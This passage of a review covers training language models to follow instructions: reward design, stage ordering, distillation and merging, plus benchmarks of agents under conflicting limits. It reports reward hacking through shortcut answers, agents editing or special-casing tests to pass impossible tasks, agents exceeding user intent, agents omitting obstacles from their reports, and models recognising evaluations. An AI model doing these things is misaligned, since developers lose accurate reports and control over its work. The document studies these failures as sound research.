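The stages also supply training data for a small reward model. If the third constraint asks for a formal tone, the response written with that constraint is labelled compliant, and the one written just before it was added is labelled non-compliant. Some of these labels will be wrong, because a response can be formal even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, but the order of the responses agreed closely with human rankings in a check of 50 groups. Code, rather than the reward model, checks constraints such as length and format.

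This training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on IFEval from 61.7% to 71.7% under loose scoring. The model's average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0%. Among these, its score fell from 51.2% to 49.9% on AIME 2024 and from 38.7% to 36.0% on AIME 2025, while its logic and science scores rose slightly.

Ren and colleagues also trained the model on 4,501 maths problems and 1,929 science questions, rewarding correct answers, so the preserved reasoning ability cannot be attributed to the constraint reward alone. Without a run that omits these questions, it is impossible to tell how much reasoning ability the model would have lost without them.

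In a follow-up, *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more models, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose IFEval score rose from 82.4% to 85.0%. They are also less optimistic about the trade-off. They report lower scores on some general benchmarks and say that training one ability often weakens the other.

### Evidence from a larger model

Nearly all these experiments use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. One exception is *Rufus-Air*, in which Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. After SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, they trained it to satisfy constraints, using 14,000 prompts with constraints that code can check and 13,000 conversations in which a language model judged some of the requirements. A response earned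 a reward only if it met every requirement.

| Benchmark | Before constraint training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| GPQA | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.6 | 86.4 |

The model gained 14 points on IFBench with no clear loss in reasoning. Chang and colleagues say they saw no serious reward hacking, but they do not report a rate of shortcuts or a score for general response quality from just before and after this stage. Since IFBench cannot detect an empty answer, it is uncertain how much the model really improved for users.

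When Chang and colleagues rewarded only what a response must contain, final answers became shorter. They attribute this to the model learning that padding can break a constraint. When they added optional qualities, bringing the total to about ten requirements per prompt, the model wrote long, redundant responses to cover as many requirements as possible. A reward meant to improve answers can therefore encourage padding if it gives credit for everything a good answer might include.

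## Ordering, mixing and merging the stages

A developer can train reasoning and instruction following one after the other, reward both in a single run, or train separate models and combine them. In a controlled experiment with two small base models, neither order worked well. When constraint training came first, it left fewer maths problems that the model could learn from, and when it came second, it undid much of the earlier maths training. Developers with longer pipelines report far less damage, possibly because their models already reason at length before the constraint stage. In the one direct comparison of ways to combine separate models, adding up their weight changes worked at least as well as the more popular on-policy distillation.

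### Maths first or constraints first

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR in a maths stage and a constraint stage, trying both orders. The maths stage used a correctness reward on 7,500 problems, and the constraint stage rewarded only responses that satisfied every constraint. They then sampled 32 responses to each test prompt and calculated pass@1, the average success rate of a single response, and best@32, the share of prompts on which at least one response succeeds.

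Pass@1 and best@32 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on each of two prompts. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its best@32, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts at a prompt, is about 97%. If training raises its success rate to 60% on one prompt and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 30% and best@32 falls to about 50%.

Maths training had this effect on instruction following in both models. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

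| Benchmark | Model | pass@1 | best@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Qwen3-8B-Base | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| IFEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| IFBench | Qwen3-8B-Base | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| IFBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.6 | −3.7 |

A user who sees one response per prompt is better off after this training. The fall in best@32 matters to a developer who plans to train on constraints next, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both successes and failures with probability

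$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If each response independently shows a behaviour with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight responses shows it is over 99% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 8% when $p$ is 0.01. A model may therefore be capable of a behaviour that is too rare for training to reinforce.

Constraint training more clearly harmed maths performance. On AIME problems, best@k fell for every number of samples from 4 to 32. On a fixed set of maths problems, the share that the model never solved rose from 20.3% to 64.1%. Wei and colleagues then trained the constraint-trained model on maths for 20 steps and tested it again on the same set.

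| | Never solved (%) | Sometimes solved (%) | Always solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before maths training | 65.6 | 33.6 | 0.8 |
| After 20 steps | 50.8 | 1.6 | 47.7 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that the share of mixed problems, which the model solves only some of the time, fell from 33.6% to 1.6%, leaving later training with almost nothing to learn from. But that fall is partly a sign of success, since the model now always solves nearly half of the problems. It is more worrying that the model still never solves 50.8% of them. That share was 11.7% after maths training alone, although that run may have been longer. More of the same training is unlikely to close the gap, because so few mixed problems remain.

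When the order was reversed, constraint training improved compliance but sharply lowered the maths accuracy gained in the first stage. Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this with KL penalties of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The two weaker penalties only delayed the loss. The 0.12 penalty preserved most of the maths accuracy but gave the smallest gain in compliance.

Each setting had only one training run, so the repeated samples don't measure how much the results would vary between runs, which could be a lot. Constraint training changed correctness by less than three points in the separate models that Wei and colleagues used to measure joint success. Those models were tested on different problems, so the results don't directly conflict, but they make it hard to say how typical the collapse in maths is.

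### The first word of a response

Much of the damage seems to come from how the model begins its response. Wei and colleagues compared the models' next-token probabilities at each position in responses written by the base model. The probabilities for the first token changed most in every comparison. On AIME problems, their average change was 10 to 107 times as large as in the body of the response.

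After maths training, the most likely first token was "Alright" or "To", as in "To solve this". After constraint training it was "Answer", and a model that states its answer first cannot use written working to find it. The tokens that constraint training promoted had average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4% in the base models.

A constraint reward does not reward the model for showing its working, and short answers often pass the checks. During constraint training, the share of responses to instruction-following prompts that relied on shortcuts, such as very brief text or lists of placeholders, rose from 4.5% to 40.1%, as classified by a language model. Among the final model's responses that passed the checks, 73.5% were shortcuts. The change in openings may therefore be a form of the reward hacking described in the previous section.

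Wei and colleagues tested whether the opening itself matters by forcing the models to begin their responses in set ways, without changing their weights. When the constraint-trained models had to open with step-by-step working, best@32 rose on both AIME and MATH-500, so some of the lost maths ability was still present. Forcing the models without constraint training to open with an answer lowered best@32 in Qwen3-8B-Base but had neutral or positive effects in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the opening cannot be the whole explanation.

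Teaching the model beforehand to open with working helped only temporarily. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50 correct maths responses that began with working, then applied constraint training. After 70 steps, the best version opened with an answer on only 3.3% of AIME 2024 responses, but after 100 steps it did so every time. A developer could instead hold the opening fixed throughout constraint training, or include maths problems so that answering too early lowers the model's reward, but this experiment tested neither.

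### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 by stage

Developers' reports cover larger models and longer pipelines. Each stage usually changes the data, reward and settings together, so the scores can show at which stage an ability improved but rarely which change caused it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores for five checkpoints of a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a separate branch, directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

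| Checkpoint | Latest training | IFEval | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning only | 46.6 | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of conversational chains of thought | 71.7 | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general data | 83.3 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

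The most informative step is from Dev1 to Dev2, where reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points and left IFEval almost unchanged. This suggests that a correctness reward doesn't have to harm instruction following in a very large model that already has some ability to follow instructions. The evidence is limited, though, because the reward also covered language consistency and IFEval's requests are easy.

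The final model, R1, follows instructions far better than R1-Zero and matches it on AIME, but still scores lower on two other benchmarks. R1 scored 71.5 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics competition, while R1-Zero scored 75.8 and 88.1.

DeepSeek also limited how long it trained on preferences, because longer training on a learned reward model could lead to reward hacking. The last reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps and included general instructions and preference rewards only in the final 400.

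The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a trade-off in the other direction. The Qwen team first trained its larger models to reason, using SFT and reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning raised the 235-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. The team then used SFT to add a mode without a chain of thought, and finally applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following.

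These last two stages improved instruction following but lowered thinking-mode scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a trade-off the team accepted. Scores fell even though the team had tried to protect reasoning during the SFT stage by training on chains of thought that the model had written itself. General training late in a pipeline can therefore weaken reasoning even when the data includes the model's own solutions.

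### Nvidia's changing order

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains one ability at a time and reports scores after each stage, so it comes closest to repeating the experiment by Wei and colleagues in a full pipeline. Nvidia began with SFT on millions of responses, many with long chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), followed by separate stages for constraints, maths and code. The scores below are for its 8-billion-parameter thinking model. ArenaHard measures the general quality of responses.

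| After stage | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2025 | ArenaHard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 66.3 | 23.2 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| RLHF | 45.5 | 23.9 | 75.1 | 89.9 |
| Constraints | 83.3 | 42.1 | 72.3 | 86.3 |
| Maths | 84.7 | 39.8 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| Code | 83.1 | 41.8 | 81.8 | 85.4 |

Preference training reduced instruction following the most, cutting the IFEval score by almost 21 points. Nvidia attributes this partly to the reward model, whose scoring can conflict with strict constraints. Maths training then raised the AIME score by eight points with little effect on instruction following.

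Nvidia's model learned maths after constraint training, and the results were very similar when Nvidia skipped the constraint stage and started maths training straight after RLHF. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that constraint training makes later maths training less effective.

Several differences could explain the better outcome. Nvidia's models had learned from millions of long solutions and wrote their reasoning in a separate section before the answer, which may have made them less likely to answer before reasoning. After each pass through the maths problems, Nvidia also removed most that the model always or never solved, so about 90% of the training samples provided a useful signal. It returned 10% of the unsolved problems to the training set in case the model had since learned to solve them.

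The constraint reward was also different. A response that broke a constraint scored 0, while a compliant one scored 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1, based on how the RLHF reward model rated it against the other responses to the same prompt. Even a poor compliant response therefore scored higher than a good non-compliant one. With this reward, the IFBench score rose by 18 points and the ArenaHard score fell by less than four.

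Nvidia found another way to protect reasoning in a hybrid model: applying the constraint reward only with thinking off. The model's AIME 2025 score stayed at about 75 during this stage, and its IFEval score with thinking on still reached 85.3. Compliance learned with thinking off evidently carried over to thinking on, so this method offers developers of hybrid models a way to improve compliance with little loss of reasoning.

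The best order changed in the next generation. For the first hybrid model, putting constraint training before RLHF gave much worse results. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Nvidia put constraint training first, because a new kind of reward model had made the effect of RLHF on instruction following negligible. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench after the constraint stage and 82.9% at the end of the pipeline, several stages later.

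Nvidia concludes that no single order is best for every model. A sensible rule is to put a stage that damages an ability before the stage that trains that ability. Developers applying this rule have to measure both instruction following and task performance before and after every stage, because the damage depends on the reward model and the starting checkpoint as well as the type of training.

### Mixing rewards in one run

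Training on both kinds of prompt in a single run avoids having to choose which to train on first. If the model starts to answer maths problems without showing its working, its correctness reward falls immediately, so later updates can correct this.

The final stage of Olmo 3, described earlier, shows that this can work. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues report these scores:

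| Benchmark | After DPO | After mixed reinforcement learning | Olmo 3.1, a later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |

Both abilities improved, and the gains in instruction following more than made up for the losses during DPO. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1 also mixed rewards and improved both, although IFEval scores rose by five points and AIME scores by less than two. Neither developer reports a run of the same length with only one of the rewards, so it is unclear how much each ability would have improved if trained alone.

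Mixing also causes delays. A batch cannot finish until its longest response does, so short answers to simple requests have to wait for long maths solutions. For this reason, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* combined only multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output, which have similar response lengths and checking times. Nvidia saw no losses from combining them, and scores rose on both IFBench and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

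Another concern is that different tasks may require conflicting changes to the model. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a very small model for mobile devices, gives this as a reason to train separate specialists instead. It does not test this argument, because it does not compare its result with a run that mixes the tasks.

Apart from rules about format and language, the training for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 rewards correctness on some prompts and compliance on others, so neither model is directly trained to solve a hard problem while following a user's constraints. A developer could add constraints to some maths problems and reward only responses that are both correct and compliant, as in the last column of the GRPO example near the start, but none of these reports tests this.

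### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores every token of it. The student gets its own mistakes corrected, as in reinforcement learning, but with much more detailed feedback. For the token $y_t$ that the student wrote after the text $h_t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t),$$

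where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student.

Suppose the prompt forbids commas and the student has written "Four pens cost 12 dollars" so far. If the student assigns a comma a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.1, the comma gets an advantage of ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. If the student assigns "and" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher assigns it 0.8, "and" gets an advantage of +0.69. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage.

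*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the method to restore a model's instruction-following after fine-tuning. The company wanted Qwen3-8B to learn its internal documents without forgetting how to follow instructions. It trained the model on the documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | IFEval (%) |
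| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval, and the model kept its new knowledge. However, this was the smaller of the two losses, and the post does not report whether distillation could also repair the model that had fallen to 45%.

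Thinking Machines included chat responses generated by Qwen3-8B itself in the SFT mixture, but no proportion of them fully preserved the model's IFEval score. Even training Qwen3-32B only on its own responses lowered its score. Thinking Machines suggests that each small batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the model gradually drifts away from the fixed data. In on-policy distillation, the student generates new responses as it changes, and the teacher keeps guiding it towards the same target.

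Distillation can also take much less compute than reinforcement learning if a suitable teacher already exists. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team in which on-policy distillation raised a small model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 74.4 using 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6 using 17,920 GPU hours. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

### Choosing the teacher

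A student model can also inherit its teacher's flaws. Wei and colleagues used their constraint-trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. After 50 steps, the student's average accuracy on 128 maths problems had fallen from 34.3% to 8.8%, and the proportion of its responses that were shortcuts had risen from 4.5% to 18.8%.

They then tried teachers from earlier in constraint training. The checkpoint from step 40 produced the most compliant student, which passed 81.4% of its attempts on IFEval. But the checkpoint from step 20 produced the only student whose maths accuracy did not fall, and its rise of 0.9 points could easily be noise. A test of four checkpoints with one run each cannot locate the ideal stopping point.

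The student in this experiment learned from one specialist, with no maths teacher. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* avoids that problem by using a different teacher for each type of prompt. Its maths teacher is the checkpoint from just after SFT, because some of the later reinforcement learning had shortened the model's reasoning. Its instruction-following teacher is a checkpoint from after the constraint stage. Developers can often use checkpoints they have already saved as teachers.

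In a test on maths alone, distillation raised Nvidia's AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25. Nvidia presents this as evidence that distillation is more efficient, but the one-point gap is less than a third of an AIME problem. The evidence is stronger on ArenaHard's hard prompts, where distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps and RLHF reached 80.7 in 160.

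Developers also use several teachers at a much larger scale. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, including one for maths and one for instruction following, into a single model. Only one teacher scores each response, so adding specialists does not increase the amount of scoring.

### Adding and averaging weights

Models trained from the same starting point can also be combined directly, without any further training. Weight averaging takes the mean of their weights. Task arithmetic adds up the changes that each specialist made:

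$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{k}(\theta_k - \theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta_k$ is specialist $k$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to apply the changes. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.53 in the maths specialist, 0.49 in the instruction-following specialist and 0.50 in the code specialist. Averaging gives 0.507, while task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.52. Averaging three models keeps only a third of each change, which protects against conflicts but dilutes what each specialist learned.

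*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with distillation. It used reinforcement learning to train maths, code and instruction-following specialists from the same Qwen3.5 model, then combined them in several ways. The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter model, and each score is an average over two benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Code | Instruction following |
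| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 60.2 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Maths specialist | 64.6 | 51.4 | 58.6 |
| Code specialist | 62.0 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| Instruction-following specialist | 57.6 | 52.8 | 64.3 |
| Weight averaging | 63.9 | 52.5 | 60.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.9 | 53.1 | 64.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 59.3 | 54.7 | 61.2 |
| On-policy distillation, rescaled | 63.3 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.2 |

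The instruction-following specialist lost almost three points in maths, while the maths specialist lost nothing in instruction following. Task arithmetic kept all of the instruction-following gain and most of the maths gain, but none of the code gain. It also had a higher overall average than either form of on-policy distillation in the 4- and 2-billion-parameter models.

Ordinary on-policy distillation lost the entire maths gain because the instruction-following teacher dominated the training. That teacher's advantages varied far more from token to token than the maths teacher's. When training of the 4-billion-parameter model began, instruction-following prompts supplied 94% of the combined gradient, even though every domain had equal weight.

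To correct this, Li, Jiang and colleagues multiply each domain's advantages by

$$w_d = \frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_d},$$

limited to between 0.25 and 4. Here $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the advantages in that domain, and $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation across all domains. If instruction-following feedback is three times as spread out as the whole batch, its weight is one third. If maths feedback is half as spread out, its weight is 2.

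This rescaling recovered most of the maths gain. Turning down the instruction-following feedback mattered more than turning up the maths feedback. Fixed weights of 2 for maths, 1 for code and 0.25 for instruction following worked about as well in the two larger models. A developer who distils from several teachers should check how much each contributes to the updates, because equal numbers of prompts do not guarantee equal influence.

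SFT on the specialists' answers had the best overall average at all three sizes, which is surprising given how much SFT can damage existing abilities. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since this method used a different amount of compute and allowed training answers of up to 16,384 tokens, twice the limit for on-policy distillation. The SFT student also beat the code specialist at code. The test stopped responses at 16,384 tokens too, so one possible reason is that training on answers within this limit taught the student to finish in time.

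These results fit poorly with the reasons developers give for preferring distillation. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, argues that averaging weights, task arithmetic and successive rounds of SFT often cause a "see-saw effect", in which one ability improves as another declines. Task arithmetic did lose the code gain at 9 billion parameters, but ordinary on-policy distillation lost the maths gain.

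Merging may be less reliable when the specialists have moved further from their starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) studies specialists that have diverged substantially and uses a merged model only to initialise distillation, because the merged model's responses are closer to the teachers' own. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) does the same with five specialists in vision and language.

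This combination makes it reasonable to try task arithmetic first. It needs no training, so a developer can test several values of $\lambda$ with little compute and distil from the specialists only if the merged model is not good enough. The test should include hard problems that have constraints, because Li, Jiang and colleagues measured maths and instruction following only on separate prompts.

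## Agents whose task conflicts with a stated limit

A language model working as an agent can run commands and edit files, so users often limit what it may do. A developer might ask an agent to fix a bug and add "do not edit the tests". If the agent cannot fix the bug within that limit, it must either break the instruction or leave the task unfinished. In one test of such cases, three leading models of 2025 broke their instructions about half the time, although two of them did so far less often when given an explicit way to stop. This evidence comes from released models, so it does not show which training stage causes the behaviour.

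### How a task reward can pay for breaking a limit

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that returns the number of days in February for a given year, and tells it not to edit the tests. The tests for 2020 and 2023 correctly require 29 and 28, but the test for 2024, a leap year, wrongly requires 28. In training, the agent earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The table shows four attempts, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

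| Attempt | Function is correct | Tests left alone | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a correct function and reports the faulty test | Yes | Yes | 0 (−1) |
| Writes a correct function and edits the faulty test | Yes | No | 1 (+1) |
| Writes a function with a special case for 2024 | No | Yes | 1 (+1) |
| Writes a function that always returns 28 | No | Yes | 0 (−1) |

The developer wanted the first attempt, but training discourages it as strongly as the careless fourth attempt and reinforces the two attempts that broke an instruction.

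This can happen even when the tests are correct. If an agent can fix a hard bug honestly 20% of the time but can make the tests pass 90% of the time by editing them, editing earns 4.5 times as much reward on average.

This conflict is sharper than one with a word limit, where a model can usually find a correct response that is short enough. In the February example, no attempt can pass the tests while following the instructions, so joint success is zero whatever the model does. A fair evaluation has to treat a justified refusal as the right outcome. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) does this when it tests agents whose goals conflict with their constraints. It counts a run as a success if the agent either reaches the goal or gives a justified refusal on an infeasible task.

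### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turned this situation into a benchmark. It used 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each solved in a single file, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent fixes real bugs in large code repositories. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected value, as in the February example. In the "conflicting" version, it added a test that contradicted an existing one by requiring a different result for the same input.

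The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. They were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore almost certainly broken an instruction. Zhong and colleagues also removed any SWE-bench task that the original fix or the unchanged code could pass.

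GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

The conflicting version is the more reliable measure. Bug reports are often vague, so an agent could mistake a single changed value for a detail missing from the report. That mistake is much harder to make when two tests require opposite results. Such mistakes may explain part of the gap between GPT-5's two scores on SWE-bench.

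More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, but that does not mean they were more willing to break instructions. An agent usually has to satisfy the unaltered tests as well, so a weaker model may try a shortcut and still fail. This could also explain why models passed more of the impossible tasks whose original versions were easy. The pass rate did not always rise with capability, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

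### Stricter wording and a way to stop

The wording of the prompt made a very large difference on LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting problems, all of which included the instruction not to modify the tests:

- The loosest told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests.
- The second left out the request to pass all the tests.
- The third asked the model to point out flawed tests, and told it that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them.
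- The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to pass.

With either of the first two prompts, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the impossible problems. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. Their scores on the original problems did not differ significantly between prompts, so the models became more compliant with no measurable loss of capability.

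The loosest prompt partly explains the rates measured under it. The user asks for all the tests to pass but supplies one that contradicts the specification, so no agent can follow both instructions. A model that writes a special case to pass that test has followed the wrong instruction, but it hasn't ignored the user. The second prompt doesn't have this problem, and the models still passed the contradictory tests most of the time.

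Stricter wording helped much less on SWE-bench. Giving the agent a way to end the task worked far better, at least for the OpenAI models. The table shows the share of conflicting SWE-bench tasks that each model passed, so lower is better.

| Model | Looser wording (%) | Strict wording (%) | Strict wording and a way to stop (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 54 | 9 |
| o3 | Not reported | 49 | 12 |
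| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 | Much smaller effect |

The agent could stop by submitting a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human and immediately ended the run. In runs without this option, the agent was told to stop if a test was wrong, but the software kept returning its failed submissions and prompting another attempt. Part of GPT-5's 54% therefore reflects a setup in which stopping did not work. Adding the option slightly reduced performance on the original tasks.

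Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across all models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, but also from 33% to 38% on the impossible ones, where a higher rate is worse. Developers who let an agent retry until the tests pass make the same trade-off, often without measuring the pass rate on impossible tasks.

Restricting an agent's access can enforce a limit that the model might not follow. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly passed the impossible tasks by editing the tests. Read-only access can't prevent special cases like the one for 2024.

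A developer could also try to train agents to stop when a task is impossible within their limits. The training set would include some tasks of this kind and reward the agent for stopping and naming the obstacle. Stopping on other tasks would earn nothing, because otherwise the model could learn to abandon hard tasks. ImpossibleBench tests only finished models, so it provides no evidence on how well such training would work.

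### Limits that an agent can meet

Agents in everyday use often face many limits, most of which do not make the task impossible. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the instructions of 50 real agents, including the coding assistant Cursor, and paired them with user requests. The 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. Some constraints concern format or content, while others concern tools, such as a ban on internet access.

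o1-mini met the largest share of individual constraints, 59.8%. QwQ-32B did best on whole prompts, meeting every constraint in 27.2% of them. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the constraints but scored 87.0% on IFEval. These scores date from May 2025, so current models may do better.

Failures seem to cluster in particular prompts. If every prompt had 12 constraints and o1-mini met each independently 59.8% of the time, it would meet all of them on about 0.2% of prompts, but it met every constraint on 26.9%. Instruction length probably explains part of the clustering, because almost no model met every constraint once the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. The number of constraints that apply also varies between prompts.

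Tool constraints were among the hardest, and o1-mini met only 43.2% of them. The most common errors were using a forbidden tool and failing to use a required one. The model met even fewer of the constraints that apply only under some condition (37.5%). When Qi and colleagues removed the condition from constraints that models had broken, the models met more than 30% of them. In those cases, the model could follow the constraint but had not recognised that it applied.

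AgentIF scores only whether a response meets the constraints, so it can't show whether obeying them made the agent worse at its task. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measures both compliance and task performance on 358 programming tasks from real repositories. Its types of constraint come from developers' actual requests to coding agents, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or changing files only in one directory. Programs and a language model check the agent's log as well as its code.

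The table gives results for six of the 19 combinations of model and agent software. The last column shows the share of tasks on which the agent passed every check, including checks on the order and priority of constraints.

| Model and software | Completed, no constraints (%) | Completed, with constraints (%) | Constraints met (%) | All checks passed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Cline | 45.3 | 43.6 | 70.1 | 19.0 |
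| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 35.5 | 37.4 | 68.9 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Cline | 33.5 | 36.9 | 64.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, OpenCode | 31.2 | 30.6 | 60.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Cline | 23.1 | 22.3 | 32.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenCode | 24.3 | 23.2 | 40.7 | 1.7 |

Adding constraints raised the agents' task completion by only 0.7 points on average across the 14 combinations in the main comparison, with individual changes from −4.1 to +4.5. As on MathIF, though, the effect may look small partly because the agents broke many of the constraints.

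Zhu and colleagues do not report how often an agent both completed a task and passed every check, but their figures give an upper limit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks and passed every check on 19.0%, so it did both on at most 19.0%. On at least 24.6% of the tasks, it produced working code but failed at least one check.

The 19.0% figure probably understates the model's compliance. Five engineers judged 94% of a sample of the constraints to be feasible. Each task has about eight constraints, so if the infeasible ones are spread at random, roughly 39% of tasks contain at least one that the agent could not meet without failing the task. An agent also fails the strict measure if it correctly sacrifices a low-priority requirement for a more important one.

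Agents kept to limits on their code changes more often than they followed procedures. On average, they met 66.6% of constraints on which files or how much code to change, but 50.1% of those on workflow and 41.0% of those on reporting. An agent can meet many of the limits by doing less, but to follow a procedure it has to carry out a step at the right moment.

### Long tasks and competing values

Compliance can also weaken during a task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents met fewer constraints when tasks became longer or tools returned unreliable results. Compliance with the user's explicit requirements fell more than compliance with common-sense ones. Agents could still produce travel plans that looked feasible but broke the explicit requirements.

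A reward for finishing the task is one plausible reason agents break stated limits. Another is that they give weight to something else their training encouraged, even when breaking the limit does not help them finish. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents worked under a system prompt that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security. They broke the prompt's constraints more often when material in their environment appealed to a safety-related value. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied strictly without this pressure but gave way to some of it.

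### What developers report

This behaviour can get worse or better from one model release to the next, according to OpenAI's reports. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In a workplace evaluation of GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that unintended outcomes, such as deleting data and sharing a dashboard too widely, were 89% less frequent than with GPT-5.6 Sol. This relative figure gives little indication of how often a user would meet the problem, since a fall from 50% to 5.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.11% are both 89% reductions.

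OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Instructions added in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

The omissions matter because a user who sets limits relies on the agent to say when it could not work within them. In the February example, an agent that writes the correct function but doesn't mention the faulty test has obeyed every limit but leaves the developer with a failing test and no explanation. The remedy in Codex resembles the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench because both change behaviour through instructions rather than further training.

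Test results may also overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites the system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes similar alignment test scores for successive models as a sign that alignment has worsened.

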